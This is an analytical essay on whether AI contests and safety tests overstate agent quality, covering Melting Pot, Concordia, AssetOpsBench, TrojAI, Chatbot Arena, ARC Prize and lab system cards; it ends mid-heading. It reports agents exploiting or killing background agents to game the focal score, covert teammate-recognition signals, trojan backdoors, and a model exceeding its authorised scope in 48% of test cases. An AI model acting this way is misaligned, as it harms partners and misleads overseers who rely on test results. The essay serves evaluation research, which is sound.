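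Southampton's programs had used the same idea in 2004, using their opening moves as the code. The Melting Pot organisers banned direct communication between agents but allowed signals through ordinary actions, so the teams were within the rules.

Qin and colleagues, who competed as rookie, had their agents identify each other in Territory by painting only the middle of the walls around them. In Harvest, their agents were supposed to turn blue, an unpopular colour, once the field was uniform. But the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue in its image-processing program and noticed only on the last day.

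Such signals can raise a score without any feedback from hidden scenarios. They work against any background agents that don't imitate them, so the advantage should persist in new scenarios of the same kind. The advantage doesn't come from adaptive overfitting, but it also isn't evidence that the agents can cooperate with strangers.

### High scores at others' expense

Agents that recognise their teammates can treat everybody else worse, and this often raised their contest score because the score counted only the focal agents' points. Suppose a focal agent in the prisoner's dilemma meets a background agent that always cooperates. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each. If the focal agent defects, it gets 5 and the background agent gets nothing. Defecting lowers the pair's total from 6 to 5 but raises the focal agent's score by 2.

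The focal agents average 3 points when they cooperate with each other and 2.5 when one exploits the other. MeltingTeam, another of the top teams, thought the ideal strategy was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against the background agents. Its agents couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart from the images, so the team trained them to cooperate with everybody.

Some scenarios do penalize defection. In one public scenario, the background agents cooperate until someone defects against them once, then defect in every later interaction. But in others, such as one where the submitted agents visit unconditional cooperators, exploitation doesn't trigger retaliation.

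Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal rewards often left the background agents with low rewards, particularly when the team had written its agents' rules by hand. In one Territory video, two focal agents kill the only background agent and then share the area. The killing frees the background agent's walls, and the rewards it loses don't affect the score.

In its *Cooperative AI Contest* announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation told entrants that agents would need to cooperate to earn high rewards. The organisers had chosen scenarios in which agents could reach their goals while also promoting everybody's welfare, but this didn't rule out other strategies that would earn higher rewards. They had also assumed that trained agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background agents, and had not accounted for hand-written rules.

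Some examples are not clearly antisocial. In one river scenario, the background agents start cleaning when a focal agent does. The focal agents line up to recognise one another, get the background agents to clean, and then switch to eating apples. Whether this is exploitation or a useful division of labour depends on how many apples the whole group gets and how fairly it shares them. Trivedi and colleagues recommend judging entries by several measures of social welfare, which would have exposed the clearer cases of antisocial behaviour.

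The winners have been described as overfitting to the focal objective, meaning that they did well on the chosen measure but poorly on what it was supposed to represent. Testing them on new scenarios would not have corrected this, because an agent that has learned to exploit cooperators can exploit unfamiliar ones too.

### Strong in some games, weak in others

The two highest-ranked teams did very well in a few games and badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues think these teams probably overfitted their training to particular games. Qin and colleagues, who came second, report strong results in the river game and Territory. They blame their poor result in Harvest on the mixed-up colour codes, which is a simpler explanation than overfitting.

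The scoring rule rewarded specialisation. Suppose one team scores 2.4, 1.3, 0.6 and 0.5 in the four games, while another scores 1.1 in all of them. The first team wins with an average of 1.2, even though it scores below the baseline in two games. If the organisers had ranked teams in each game and averaged the ranks, the two would have tied. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that ranking by game would have been better.

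When the organisers dropped the best and worst quarter of episodes and averaged the rest, the ranking stayed the same but the scores were much closer together. Extreme results had therefore widened the winners' lead.

Qin and colleagues' paper also gives a small clue about the leaderboard's effect. In a passage apparently written before the final results, they place their team in the top five overall, and it finished second. The team therefore stayed in the top five when the test changed. Its rank doesn't show whether its score fell, because rivals' scores may have fallen further.

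### What the ability profiles add

The organisers labelled each of the 51 final scenarios with the demands it places on agents, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used these labels to estimate each entry's abilities in *Beyond the high score*. They concluded that the top entries were more likely than others to do well in scenarios that did not require prosocial abilities.

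There were 16 possible demands. Tešić and colleagues dropped duplicates and kept only those that went with lower scores, which left seven: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, dealing with newcomers, acting under time pressure and playing as a visitor. They fitted a separate statistical model to each entry. Its expected score in a scenario is a product of seven factors:

$$\Lambda=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\lambda_j,\qquad \lambda_j=\begin{cases}\theta_j & \text{if the scenario demands ability } j\\ \rho & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

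Here $\theta_j$ is the estimated chance that the entry has ability $j$. The *base chance* $\rho$ describes how well the entry does when a scenario doesn't demand that ability. An entry's expected score in a scenario with none of the seven demands is therefore $\rho^7$.

The table applies the formula to the published estimates for two entries, the winning team's best one and one from a team further down the ranking. Scores are again on a scale from the lowest in the data to the highest:

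| Demands in the scenario | Winner's best entry | Team 8's entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Playing as a visitor | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Following conventions | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Reciprocity | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The winner's advantage disappeared in scenarios that required reciprocity, but it remained when the agents had to follow conventions and grew when they were visitors. The winner was therefore not worse at everything that requires social skill.

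The finding about base chances is also less surprising than it seems. Tešić and colleagues kept only demands that lowered scores on average, so entries were bound to do better overall without them. Several demands occur in only a few scenarios, so $\rho$ enters most of the predictions. An entry with a high average score will therefore almost automatically have a high base chance.

The differences between the estimated abilities are more informative. Some lower-ranked entries were better at reciprocity, conventions or dealing with newcomers than some higher-ranked ones, which would be unlikely if the contest had ranked teams mainly by these abilities. But the model doesn't account for which game is being played. If most scenarios with a certain demand come from one game, a weakness at that game may look like a missing social ability. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and the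 sparseness of the labels.

They also suggest that leading teams may have targeted scenarios where cooperation brought little benefit. That is possible, but general skill at finding apples, claiming walls and avoiding zaps would produce much the same pattern of results.

### Familiar scenarios or fitted agents

The organisers created the hidden scenarios from the same types as the public ones, varying features such as the number of focal agents and the mix of background agents. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the hidden scenarios ended up too similar to the public ones, and recommend more variety in future.

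Similarity between the evaluation scenarios and the public ones would help any team that had prepared well for the public scenarios, even without practice feedback. Its high scores would be accurate for scenarios of this kind but would overstate how well its agents cope with co-players unlike those in the public scenarios. Comparing practice and final scores would not reveal the problem, because both come from the same 51 scenarios.

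To isolate the effect of resubmission, researchers would need to know which 12 scenarios the organisers used for practice. Tešić and colleagues have published the final scores by scenario, so with that list anyone could compare each entry's average in the 12 with its average in the other 39. Given the standard deviation of 0.22 above, the difference for a single entry would vary by about 0.07 by chance, so a gap would have to be about twice that size to stand out.

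Entries from the development phase may also serve as a useful control group, because teams could choose them for the final and no hidden score had influenced them. If entries from the practice phase do unusually well in the 12 scenarios compared with the development entries, the likely reason is that teams adjusted their entries to the scores or used the scores to select them. Subtracting the development entries' results would remove differences in difficulty that affect all entries equally.

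AIcrowd's records could provide a more direct answer. The platform packaged every submission's code to run on its servers. If the organisers still have those packages, they could run each team's first and last practice submissions in all 51 scenarios. A team that learned to cooperate better should have gained about as much in the 39 other scenarios as in the 12 practice ones. If its gain is mostly in the 12, the team fitted its agents to the practice test.

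## The Concordia 2024 and AssetOpsBench 2025 contests

Two later contests kept the final test separate from the scores that teams saw during development, which the 2023 Melting Pot contest had only partly done. After the 2024 Concordia contest, several entrants reported that their agents had scored much higher in development than in the final. The organisers suspect overfitting, but they also changed the settings and co-players for the final, and nobody has published the two sets of scores. The 2025 AssetOpsBench organisers published both sets. Planning scores fell by an average of 11.3 points between development and the final, but each test had only 11 questions, and lucky development scores and harder final questions could explain most of the fall.

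### Text games with one fixed model

Concordia is an open-source framework for games in ordinary language. Agents describe what they want to do, and another language model, the Game Master, decides what happens. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe the contest's five games:

- Fruit merchants haggle over prices for several rounds.
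- Workers decide each day whether to strike. A large enough strike raises everybody's wages, but strikers lose their pay.
- Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers on side.
- Reality-show contestants talk, then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

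Teams wrote only the code around the language model. This code stores an agent's memories, does calculations and composes prompts. Every entry ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google released in 2024, so no team could win by paying for a stronger one. The results therefore come from a single weak model, which at times produced no meaningful output.

### Public practice and a new final test

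For about two months, teams could submit an agent once every 24 hours and get an automated score on a public set of scenarios, so a team could have collected about 60 scores. The 197 participants made 878 attempts in total, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation.

The final used 14 held-out scenarios. The organisers kept the five games but changed the time and place of the story, the number of players and the co-players. As in Melting Pot, entries played in both resident and visitor mode.

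The practice scenarios were public, so a team could run them on its own computers, read every line of dialogue, and overfit its agent to them without using the leaderboard. Many teams probably relied on the leaderboard too. Of the 20 teams that answered a survey, 14 felt short of computing power and 16 used contest submissions to find faults in their agents. Neither the teams' own tests nor the leaderboard used the 14 final scenarios, so fitting an agent to the practice scenarios could inflate its leaderboard rank but not its final score.

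Teams also learned from each other's scores. Entrants told Smith and colleagues that they watched which agents ranked highly and tried to guess rivals' methods from the agents' names. A few teams disguised their agents' names to prevent this. The theory of reused holdouts is usually about what one team learns from its own scores, so it may underestimate how much a public leaderboard reveals.

### A mean score of 0.426

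The organisers rescaled the scores in each scenario so that 0 was the lowest theoretically possible score and 1 the highest. The average entry scored 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. This standard error applies only to these 14 scenarios. Average scores differed widely between them, reaching almost 0.9 in one, so the uncertainty about scores in new scenarios is much larger.

A low average is not evidence of overfitting, because the theoretical maximum may be out of reach with a given set of co-players and some of the skills were hard for these agents. Entries scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

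Only five entries did significantly better than the "rational agent", a ready-made baseline. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, the organisers' summary of results, counts 15 entries above the best baseline. Both numbers can be right, because 15 entries ranked above the rational agent but most of their leads were too small to rule out chance.

### Elo ratings and the cross-play final

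The games' settings varied at random, which made raw scores hard to compare, so the organisers ranked entries by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Elo converts pairwise wins and losses into a number. An entry rated $d$ points above another should beat it in this share of comparisons:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The top five entries were within 26 points of each other, so the first should have beaten the fifth only 54% of the time.

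To choose a winner, the organisers then had the best entries play with each other. Smith and colleagues refer to a top five in one place and a top six in another, apparently because the six finalists in their results are five entries and the rational agent:

| Agent | Elo with the organisers' co-players | Elo in the cross-play final | Place in the final by three voting methods |
|---|---|---|---|
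| Megamind | 1588 (1st of 26) | 1433 (6th) | 4th |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) | 2nd |
| Super Agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) | 5th |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) | 1st |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) | 3rd |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) | 6th |

Megamind had the highest rating in the first round and the lowest in the final, below even the baseline. The voting methods ranked it fourth instead, so its exact place is uncertain, but no method put it near the top. Its developers had given it several "expert" personalities and let it pick one to counter its opponents. Perhaps those personalities suited the organisers' co-players better than they suited other entries, though nobody has tested this. The fall may have had nothing to do with leaderboard feedback, because the final also replaced the co-players.

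The choice of ranking method also mattered. The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, came fourth by Elo in the first round, but eighth by one voting method and 13th by an experimental one. Either of the last two methods would have kept it out of a five-entry final.

Two teams, Secret AIgent and Sherlock, designed agents to recognise copies of themselves, as several Melting Pot teams had done. This did not help them much here, since they came 20th and 23rd respectively.

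### The drop that entrants reported

Smith and colleagues report that multiple participants said their agents scored much higher on the development scenarios than in the final evaluation. They think this may indicate overfitting to particular scenarios rather than a basic limit on how well language models can cooperate.

That is plausible, but the final may also have been harder. During development, the organisers made all the co-players inclined to cooperate. In some final scenarios they were not, so an agent that trusted everybody would lose points there even if its team had never seen a leaderboard score. Entrants also complained that the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which made earlier scores a poor baseline.

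The reports may exaggerate the drop. A team that remembers the best of 60 practice scores and compares it with one final score will usually see a drop from selection alone. Teams whose scores fell also had more reason to mention it than teams whose scores held up.

The published Elo ratings in this contest can't show whether scores fell overall between development and the final, because they average 1500 both for the 26 agents in the first round and for the six in the final. If every agent had lost half its score, the ratings would look the same.

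The rational agent could serve as a control, because no team was adjusting it in response to the leaderboard. If its raw score fell as much as the entries' scores did from development to the final, the final was probably just harder. If the entries' scores fell more, selection, overfitting or both would be likely causes. Smith and colleagues give no development scores for the rational agent or the entries, so the drops can't yet be compared.

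In the survey, teams that tried other core ideas before settling on one finished 10th on average, compared with 22nd for teams that had not. This hints that trying many things did no harm, but the sample is small, and stronger teams may try more ideas.

### Industrial agents with a common goal

AssetOpsBench tests teams of agents on maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers. One agent retrieves sensor data, another matches faults to the sensors that can detect them, a third handles forecasting models, and a fourth searches maintenance records. All four work for the same user, so they have to coordinate, but their interests don't conflict. Unlike the players in the river game, none of them gains by leaving the work to the others.

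The AssetOpsBench contest had two tracks. In the planning track, entrants wrote the prompt that breaks a request into steps for the four agents. In the execution track, they wrote the code that carries out the steps. Every entry used the same model, Llama 3 70B. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* reports that 149 teams registered but only 11 received a full ranking in both tracks. The contest log contains 300 attempts; the platform's total of 507 includes submissions after the deadline.

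CODS, the data-science conference that hosted the contest, allowed each team 50 submissions, shared among its members. The leaderboard used 11 questions. The organisers then ran each team's highest-scoring entry in each track on 11 other questions.

The 11 leaderboard questions came from a public pool of 141, but teams didn't know which ones had been chosen, so the questions were a real holdout. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *AssetOpsBench-Live* that the platform returned scores instead of raw records of what the agents did. After each submission, a team could see whether it had passed each question on each of six criteria, a total of 66 yes/no results. Each question kept the same number between submissions, so a team could tell which questions a change had fixed or broken.

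In theory, these were good conditions for adaptive overfitting. One team, WaterLevel, made 31 successful submissions in the execution track, or 2.8 per question, compared with a maximum of 1.7 per scenario in Melting Pot's scheduled practice phase. An agent can also treat each test item differently much more easily here than in the river game, because it can read the question.

In the published CODS questions, eight of the 11 hidden ones are about machines that also appear in the leaderboard questions, two are about the forecasting software, and one is about another chiller. For example, a leaderboard question asks for all events on one machine in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart asks for the first week of that month. The organisers had promised final questions from different datasets and asset classes, and the main text of the retrospective describes the hidden questions as coming from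 unseen asset classes. The distribution shift was therefore smaller than this description suggests, although even small changes of wording can make a question harder.

### A ranking based mostly on public scores

The score in each track was

$$C=0.6\,S_{\text{public}}+0.3\,S_{\text{hidden}}+0.1\,\tau$$

where $S$ is the percentage of questions passed and $\tau$ measures how closely the output matches a reference in meaning. The final score was 40% planning and 60% execution. The organisers left $\tau$ on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other scores ran from 0 to 100, so it hardly affected the result.

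Each question was worth 9.09 points before weighting. A leaderboard question added 5.45 points to a track score, and a hidden question added 2.73. If a team gained $d$ points on the leaderboard by overfitting, and the gain disappeared on the hidden questions, its track score still rose by $0.6d$. For Melting Pot, the rise was about $0.24d$.

The retrospective lists enough scores to recalculate the result for three teams. The last column uses hidden scores alone, with the same 40/60 weights:

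| Team | Planning, public → hidden | Execution, public → hidden | Official score | Hidden score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Maintenance Crew (1st) | 71.4 → 45.5 | 72.7 → 45.5 | 57.0 | 45.5 |
| WaterLevel (2nd) | 72.7 → 54.5 | 63.6 → 54.5 | 56.8 | 54.5 |
| BlueCube (4th) | 72.7 → 54.5 | 45.5 → 63.6 | 51.9 | 60.0 |

Ranking the three teams by hidden scores alone would reverse their order, which shows how little the hidden test counted. BlueCube's hidden-score lead over Smart Maintenance Crew comes from only one more planning question and two more execution questions, so it doesn't prove that BlueCube had the best agents.

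First place also depended on scoring choices unrelated to overfitting. Smart Maintenance Crew won by 0.23 points, but WaterLevel would have won if the organisers had weighted the two tracks equally or put $\tau$ on the same scale as the other scores.

### Why planning scores fell

The results for all the entries that took the hidden test are as follows. The intervals in the last row are approximate, and the text below explains how to calculate them:

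| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Mean change | −11.3 | −1.4 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| 95% interval for the correlation | 0.36 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

Part of the drop in planning scores may come from the hidden questions being harder. Every run failed the same four of the 11 hidden questions, so the highest possible score was 7 out of 11, or 63.6. On the leaderboard, every run failed the same two questions and only two of 243 runs solved another, so the practical limit was 8 out of 11, or 72.7. An entry that reached both limits would lose 9.1 points without any overfitting.

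The organisers credit one planning entry's worked examples with making it generalise better than three other entries that also scored 72.7 but lost 18.2 points. The difference is a single question. The organisers found no meaningful change from the starter template in one of those three, BlueCube's entry, although they did not have its source code. If they are right, an entry with almost nothing to overfit lost as many points as two elaborate ones.

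Luck probably explains more of the drop. The organisers published the share $p_i$ of runs that passed each question. If a run passes the questions independently at these rates, its score has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{100}{11}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{11}p_i(1-p_i)}$$

This comes to 11.5 points for the leaderboard questions and 10.5 for the hidden ones. Both figures somewhat overstate how much luck affects a single entry's score, because the rates mix strong and weak entries.

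Most teams reached their best score within five successful submissions. An average run scored 43 on the leaderboard questions, and the best of five such runs would score about 57. The entries the organisers selected for the hidden test averaged 54. Picking the best of a few runs could therefore produce scores this high even if no team learned from the feedback.

Selection should have lowered the execution scores too, but they fell by only 1.4 points. The 9.9-point difference between the tracks may be due to chance, though, because it is only about 1.8 standard errors.

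The average score of the entries selected for the hidden test, taken over both tracks, fell from 54.2 on the leaderboard to 46.8 on the hidden test. In an appendix to their retrospective, the organisers conclude that the agents had not overfitted, because runs passed 47.0% of the hidden questions and only 43.3% of the leaderboard questions. This comparison is misleading because the leaderboard figure includes every attempt, while only the selected entries took the hidden test.

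### What a correlation of −0.13 can show

In the execution track, teams with high public scores did no better on the hidden questions than teams with low ones. The organisers conclude that public execution scores don't predict hidden performance, but thirteen teams are too few to support that conclusion.

The usual approximate interval for a correlation $r$ among $n$ teams uses Fisher's transformation:

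$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With $r=-0.13$ and $n=13$, the interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so the data are compatible with a moderately useful leaderboard, a useless one, or one that ranks teams in roughly the wrong order. The true uncertainty is probably a little larger, because the 13 teams shared only five different public scores.

A low correlation is also what one would expect from such short tests. Suppose the public and hidden questions measured exactly the same skill, and the teams' true pass rates had a standard deviation of 8 points. With the noise estimated above, the expected correlation between the two scores would be

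$$\frac{8^2}{\sqrt{(8^2+11.5^2)(8^2+10.5^2)}}\approx 0.35$$

To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.35 from zero, a contest would need about 60 teams.

The leaderboard may still have been less informative for execution than for planning. If the two tracks are treated as independent, their correlations differ by about 2.5 standard errors. However, an appendix gives the planning correlation as 0.62 instead of 0.69, with a p-value consistent with a sample of the 11 fully ranked teams. With that figure, the difference falls to about 1.8 standard errors.

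### Whether more submissions meant larger gaps

In the few published cases, the teams that submitted most weren't the ones that lost most on the hidden questions. If teams had overfitted by responding to feedback, they generally should have been. WaterLevel kept improving its planning entry after its 20th submission and reached 72.7 only in the last days of the contest. It lost 18.2 points on the hidden questions, the same as BlueCube's apparently unmodified template. In execution, WaterLevel made more submissions than any other team and lost 9.1 points, while Smart Maintenance Crew lost 27.3.

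Scores over time don't look like steady overfitting either. The team Infinity made 31 planning submissions but never improved on its fifth. Most other teams also levelled off early, perhaps because they had solved nearly every question anyone could solve, or because an early lucky score was hard to beat.

The execution results look more like regression to the mean, in which unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The entry with the highest public score fell from 72.7 to 45.5. BlueCube's entry rose from 45.5 to 63.6, which the organisers attribute to using a fallback agent when the first one failed. The fallback may well have helped, but getting two more questions right by luck would have the same effect.

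All this evidence comes from a handful of teams. The organisers ran only each team's best entry on the hidden questions, so nobody knows how its earlier entries would have done. The organisers still have the code for many of those entries, and running a team's first and last entries on the hidden questions would show whether its gains carried over.

### What each contest could detect

AssetOpsBench had the better published data but too few questions. By the noise estimates above, the gap between an entry's two scores varies by about 15.6 points from luck alone. A gap would have to exceed about 31 points to be distinguishable from luck, and the largest published gap is 27.3. The organisers would need about 130 questions in each test to detect a gap of 9 points in a single entry.

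The four specialist agents stayed the same in both phases, so adding more questions would not show whether an entry had adapted to them. For example, if an entrant learns that the maintenance-records agent gives better answers to short requests, the entry's scores will improve on both the leaderboard and the hidden test. That advantage may vanish if the agent is replaced.

Concordia's final could reveal this kind of dependence because it introduced new co-players and then had entries play with each other. But the organisers changed the scenarios and the co-players together, so even a full set of development and final scores would not show which change hurt an entry. They could find out by also running each entry in the old scenarios with new co-players, and in new scenarios with the old co-players. An entry overfitted to the old scenarios would lose points mainly in the new ones, while an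 entry overfitted to the old co-players would lose points mainly with new co-players. Running the rational agent in the same combinations would show how much harder each change made the test.

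## What this means for safety benchmarks

When a contest score is slightly too high, the wrong team may win a prize. The same error is more serious when a developer uses the score to argue that its agents will cooperate safely, because it may then deploy agents that exploit their partners. The developer can also act as a repeat submitter, revising its model after each failure and testing it again, and it may release the first version that passes.

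A pass mark is also more sensitive than a ranking to errors that affect every entry. Models kept nearly the same order on the rebuilt ImageNet test, but with a pass mark of 75%, ResNet-152 would have passed the old test with 78.3% and failed the new one with 67.0%. Harder photographs caused most of that drop, but passing the old test would still have been misleading about the model's performance on the new photographs.

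Repeated submissions can also make it more likely that a model passes by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 0.80, a model's true average is 0.75, and the test has 50 scenarios. If scores vary between scenarios with the standard deviation of 0.22 estimated for Melting Pot, the model has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tries ten versions with the same true average, each on 50 new scenarios, the chance that at least one passes is 43%. If ten nearly identical versions all face the same 50 scenarios, the chance stays near 5% because they mostly pass or fail together, but the developer learns something about those scenarios from each result.

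### TrojAI's sequestered holdout

The most direct evidence from high-stakes testing comes from TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Teams wrote detectors for trojans, hidden backdoors that make an AI model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. A detector that misses a trojan could let a sabotaged model into use.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes three sets of models. Teams had the training set. The evaluators scored every submission on the test set, but during the contest they ran only the best detectors on the sequestered holdout. Afterwards, they ran every detector from the February 2021 image round on all three sets. Teams that had memorised the training models would do much better on those than on the hidden ones. If teams had learned about the test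 set from repeated scores, they would do much better on it than on the holdout.

Detectors often did better on the training set, but the evaluators did not find test scores significantly better than holdout scores. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but badly on both hidden sets. Its fifth submission did worse on the training models but better on both hidden sets, and it met the target for the round.

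This is the comparison that the Melting Pot and Concordia organisers never published, and the result is reassuring. But it covers only one round, and the report illustrates it with graphs for three teams, so a small advantage on the test set could have gone unnoticed. A separate analysis of 14 good detectors from that round supports this result, with the choice of data set changing their accuracy by an estimated 0.2 percentage points or so.

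The detectors had a different weakness. When the evaluators tested detectors from three image rounds on models from each other's rounds, many did well only on their own round. One team's detectors did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. A fresh holdout from round 3 would not have revealed this. The equivalent in a cooperation test is an agent that copes with new free riders of a familiar type but fails with a type the test left out.

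### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

TrojAI's evaluators kept every score, but a commercial developer may be able to choose which scores the public sees. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into a rating much like Elo. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for unreleased models on the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4 (43 including a separate image leaderboard) and 10 from Google. A company could test many variants privately and publish only the best one's rating.

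To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena, which runs the site, correctly points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap. A gap of 17 points is ordinary for ratings with margins of about 21. But ordinary noise is enough to inflate the rating of a variant selected for scoring highest. If 27 equally good variants had margins that wide, the highest-rated one would be rated just over 20 points too high on average. LMArena estimates that the inflation is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new users vote.

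Singh and colleagues' simulations gave larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, giving about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. That seems right, because gaining 100 points from ten variants requires their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65, while gaining 50 from twenty requires one of about 27. If variants really differ that much in quality, some of the gain is real, because the company has found a better model.

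LMArena promised that if a developer tests more than ten variants in parallel, it will label the released model's rating provisional until the model has received 2,000 votes after release. New votes reduce the bias from choosing the highest-scoring variant, but slowly if the old votes stay in the average. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, a bias of 11 points would still be about 7. A safety test should discard the scores used to choose the variant and count only new ones.

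New votes cannot remove an advantage gained from training on the same type of question. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but other tasks benefited little. LMArena replied that the experiment doesn't show an equal gain on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge. Safety testers should still worry about a large gain that hardly extends beyond one style of test.

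Singh and colleagues also say that only some companies knew they could test many variants, while LMArena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and applies to everyone. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since LMArena is defending its own policy and several of the researchers build models that compete on the site.

### ARC Prize divides its hidden test

The ARC Prize's organisers, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, write in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) that the roughly 10,000 scores on the contest's 100 hidden tasks posed a significant risk of overfitting. They had not changed the tasks since 2019 and had used them for leaderboard scores in four contests.

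For the next contest, the organizers wrote harder tasks and split the hidden ones into two sets. One set of 120 tasks supplied the scores during the contest and another 120 decided the final ranking (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so the ranking no longer depended on the leaderboard set. The contest received 15,154 entries. If all of them were scored, that is about 126 per leaderboard task, which means the new leaderboard set got as much use in one season as the old set had in five years.

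The organisers expected the split to eliminate the risk of overfitting to the final set, and it should if they use that set only once. But they also planned to continue the contest on the same benchmark in 2026. If the final tasks stay the same, entrants can start from winning programs that those tasks helped to select. This would leak far less information about the tasks than thousands of leaderboard scores would, but the final set would no longer be a fully independent test.

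Comparing scores across the old sets would not show how much overfitting occurred, because the sets differed in difficulty. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported evidence that the public tasks were easier than the private ones, and listed small samples and overfitting to the public examples among the possible reasons. For the new benchmark, the organisers evened out the difficulty of the sets and checked that at least two people could solve each task.

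### What laboratories disclose about retesting

AI companies run many of their own safety tests, so they can repeat them as often as they like. They report the results in system cards, which are documents published with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some of the information needed to judge whether the model had adapted to its tests. For example, in one test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get forbidden help from a model, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This is similar to testing agents with co-players that were held out of training.

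Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment evaluations it had built after training the model. Later that month it updated some of these evaluations and published Astra's results on the new versions. It also retired several tests that recent models almost always pass.

Developers reuse some tests deliberately. For example, OpenAI checks that each new model resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Such regression tests show whether known faults have returned, but a perfect score is weak evidence about unknown faults, because the developer has had every opportunity to fix the known ones.

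A test built from a recent failure can have the same limitation. After an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model will go beyond its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the previous model did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. This drop could reflect a general improvement or a fix for this type of situation. Tests with quite different temptations would help to distinguish the two.

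OpenAI requires models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them internally. If a developer revises a model after it fails such a test and then repeats the same test, a later pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt. To interpret a pass, outsiders would need to know how many versions were tested, what each scored, and whether the test changed between attempts.

Developers can also choose among settings of a single model. Fortune (2026) pointed out a note in OpenAI's announcement that Astra's benchmark scores were "the maximum at any effort". The highest score is a reasonable measure of what a model can do, but a safety claim should rest on the lowest score among the settings users can choose.

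### A final test that runs once

Adaptive overfitting in the practice phase can't inflate final scores if the final test shares no scenarios with that phase and each developer takes it only once. In both the Melting Pot and AssetOpsBench contests, practice gains could affect the final result.

Final tests require a steady supply of new scenarios. Once developers have seen their results on a test, it is useful only for practice, so a developer that fails needs an unused test for its next attempt. Each new test also gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. In the example with ten bad versions, testers could cut the chance that at least one passes from 43% to 5% by requiring a score of about 0.83 instead of 0.80. But a good model with a true average of 0.85 would then fail 26% of the time instead of 5%.

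### New families of co-players

Agents can do well in unseen scenarios because the co-players resemble familiar ones. To check for this, organisers can reserve whole families of co-players for the final, such as agents that punish anyone who zaps, or agents from a different training method. TrojAI's evaluators did much the same when they ran detectors on models from other rounds.

Writing many scenarios for a few families is a poor use of effort. Suppose the final has 200 scenarios, and differences between families account for 20% of the variance in scores. With ten families of 20 scenarios each, Kish's design effect is $1+0.2\times19=4.8$, so the 200 scenarios give about as much precision as 42 independent ones. With 40 families of five, they give about as much as 111.

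New families also make a drop in scores harder to interpret, so testers should run untuned reference agents against the same co-players.

### Submission caps and linked accounts

A cap on submissions works only if organisers apply it to developers rather than accounts. In AssetOpsBench, 78 of the 149 registered teams listed more than one username, and four of the 11 ranked teams used different accounts for the two tracks. Every member had to enrol separately, so this is not evidence of cheating. But the platform recorded accounts, and the organisers had to match them to teams by hand. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* recommends shared team accounts or a public record of who submitted what.

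The same contest shows a drawback of caps. Of its 300 logged attempts, 53 failed technical checks and produced no score, but they still counted towards a team's limit of 50. Capping the number of scored attempts instead would give the same protection without penalising packaging errors.

Singh and colleagues propose limiting how many private variants a developer can test at a time, for example to three. That would reduce the advantage of large companies, but a developer that tests three new variants every month would still test 36 in a year. A cap also can't stop a company from building an imitation of the test and practising on that.

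### Pass or fail and nothing else

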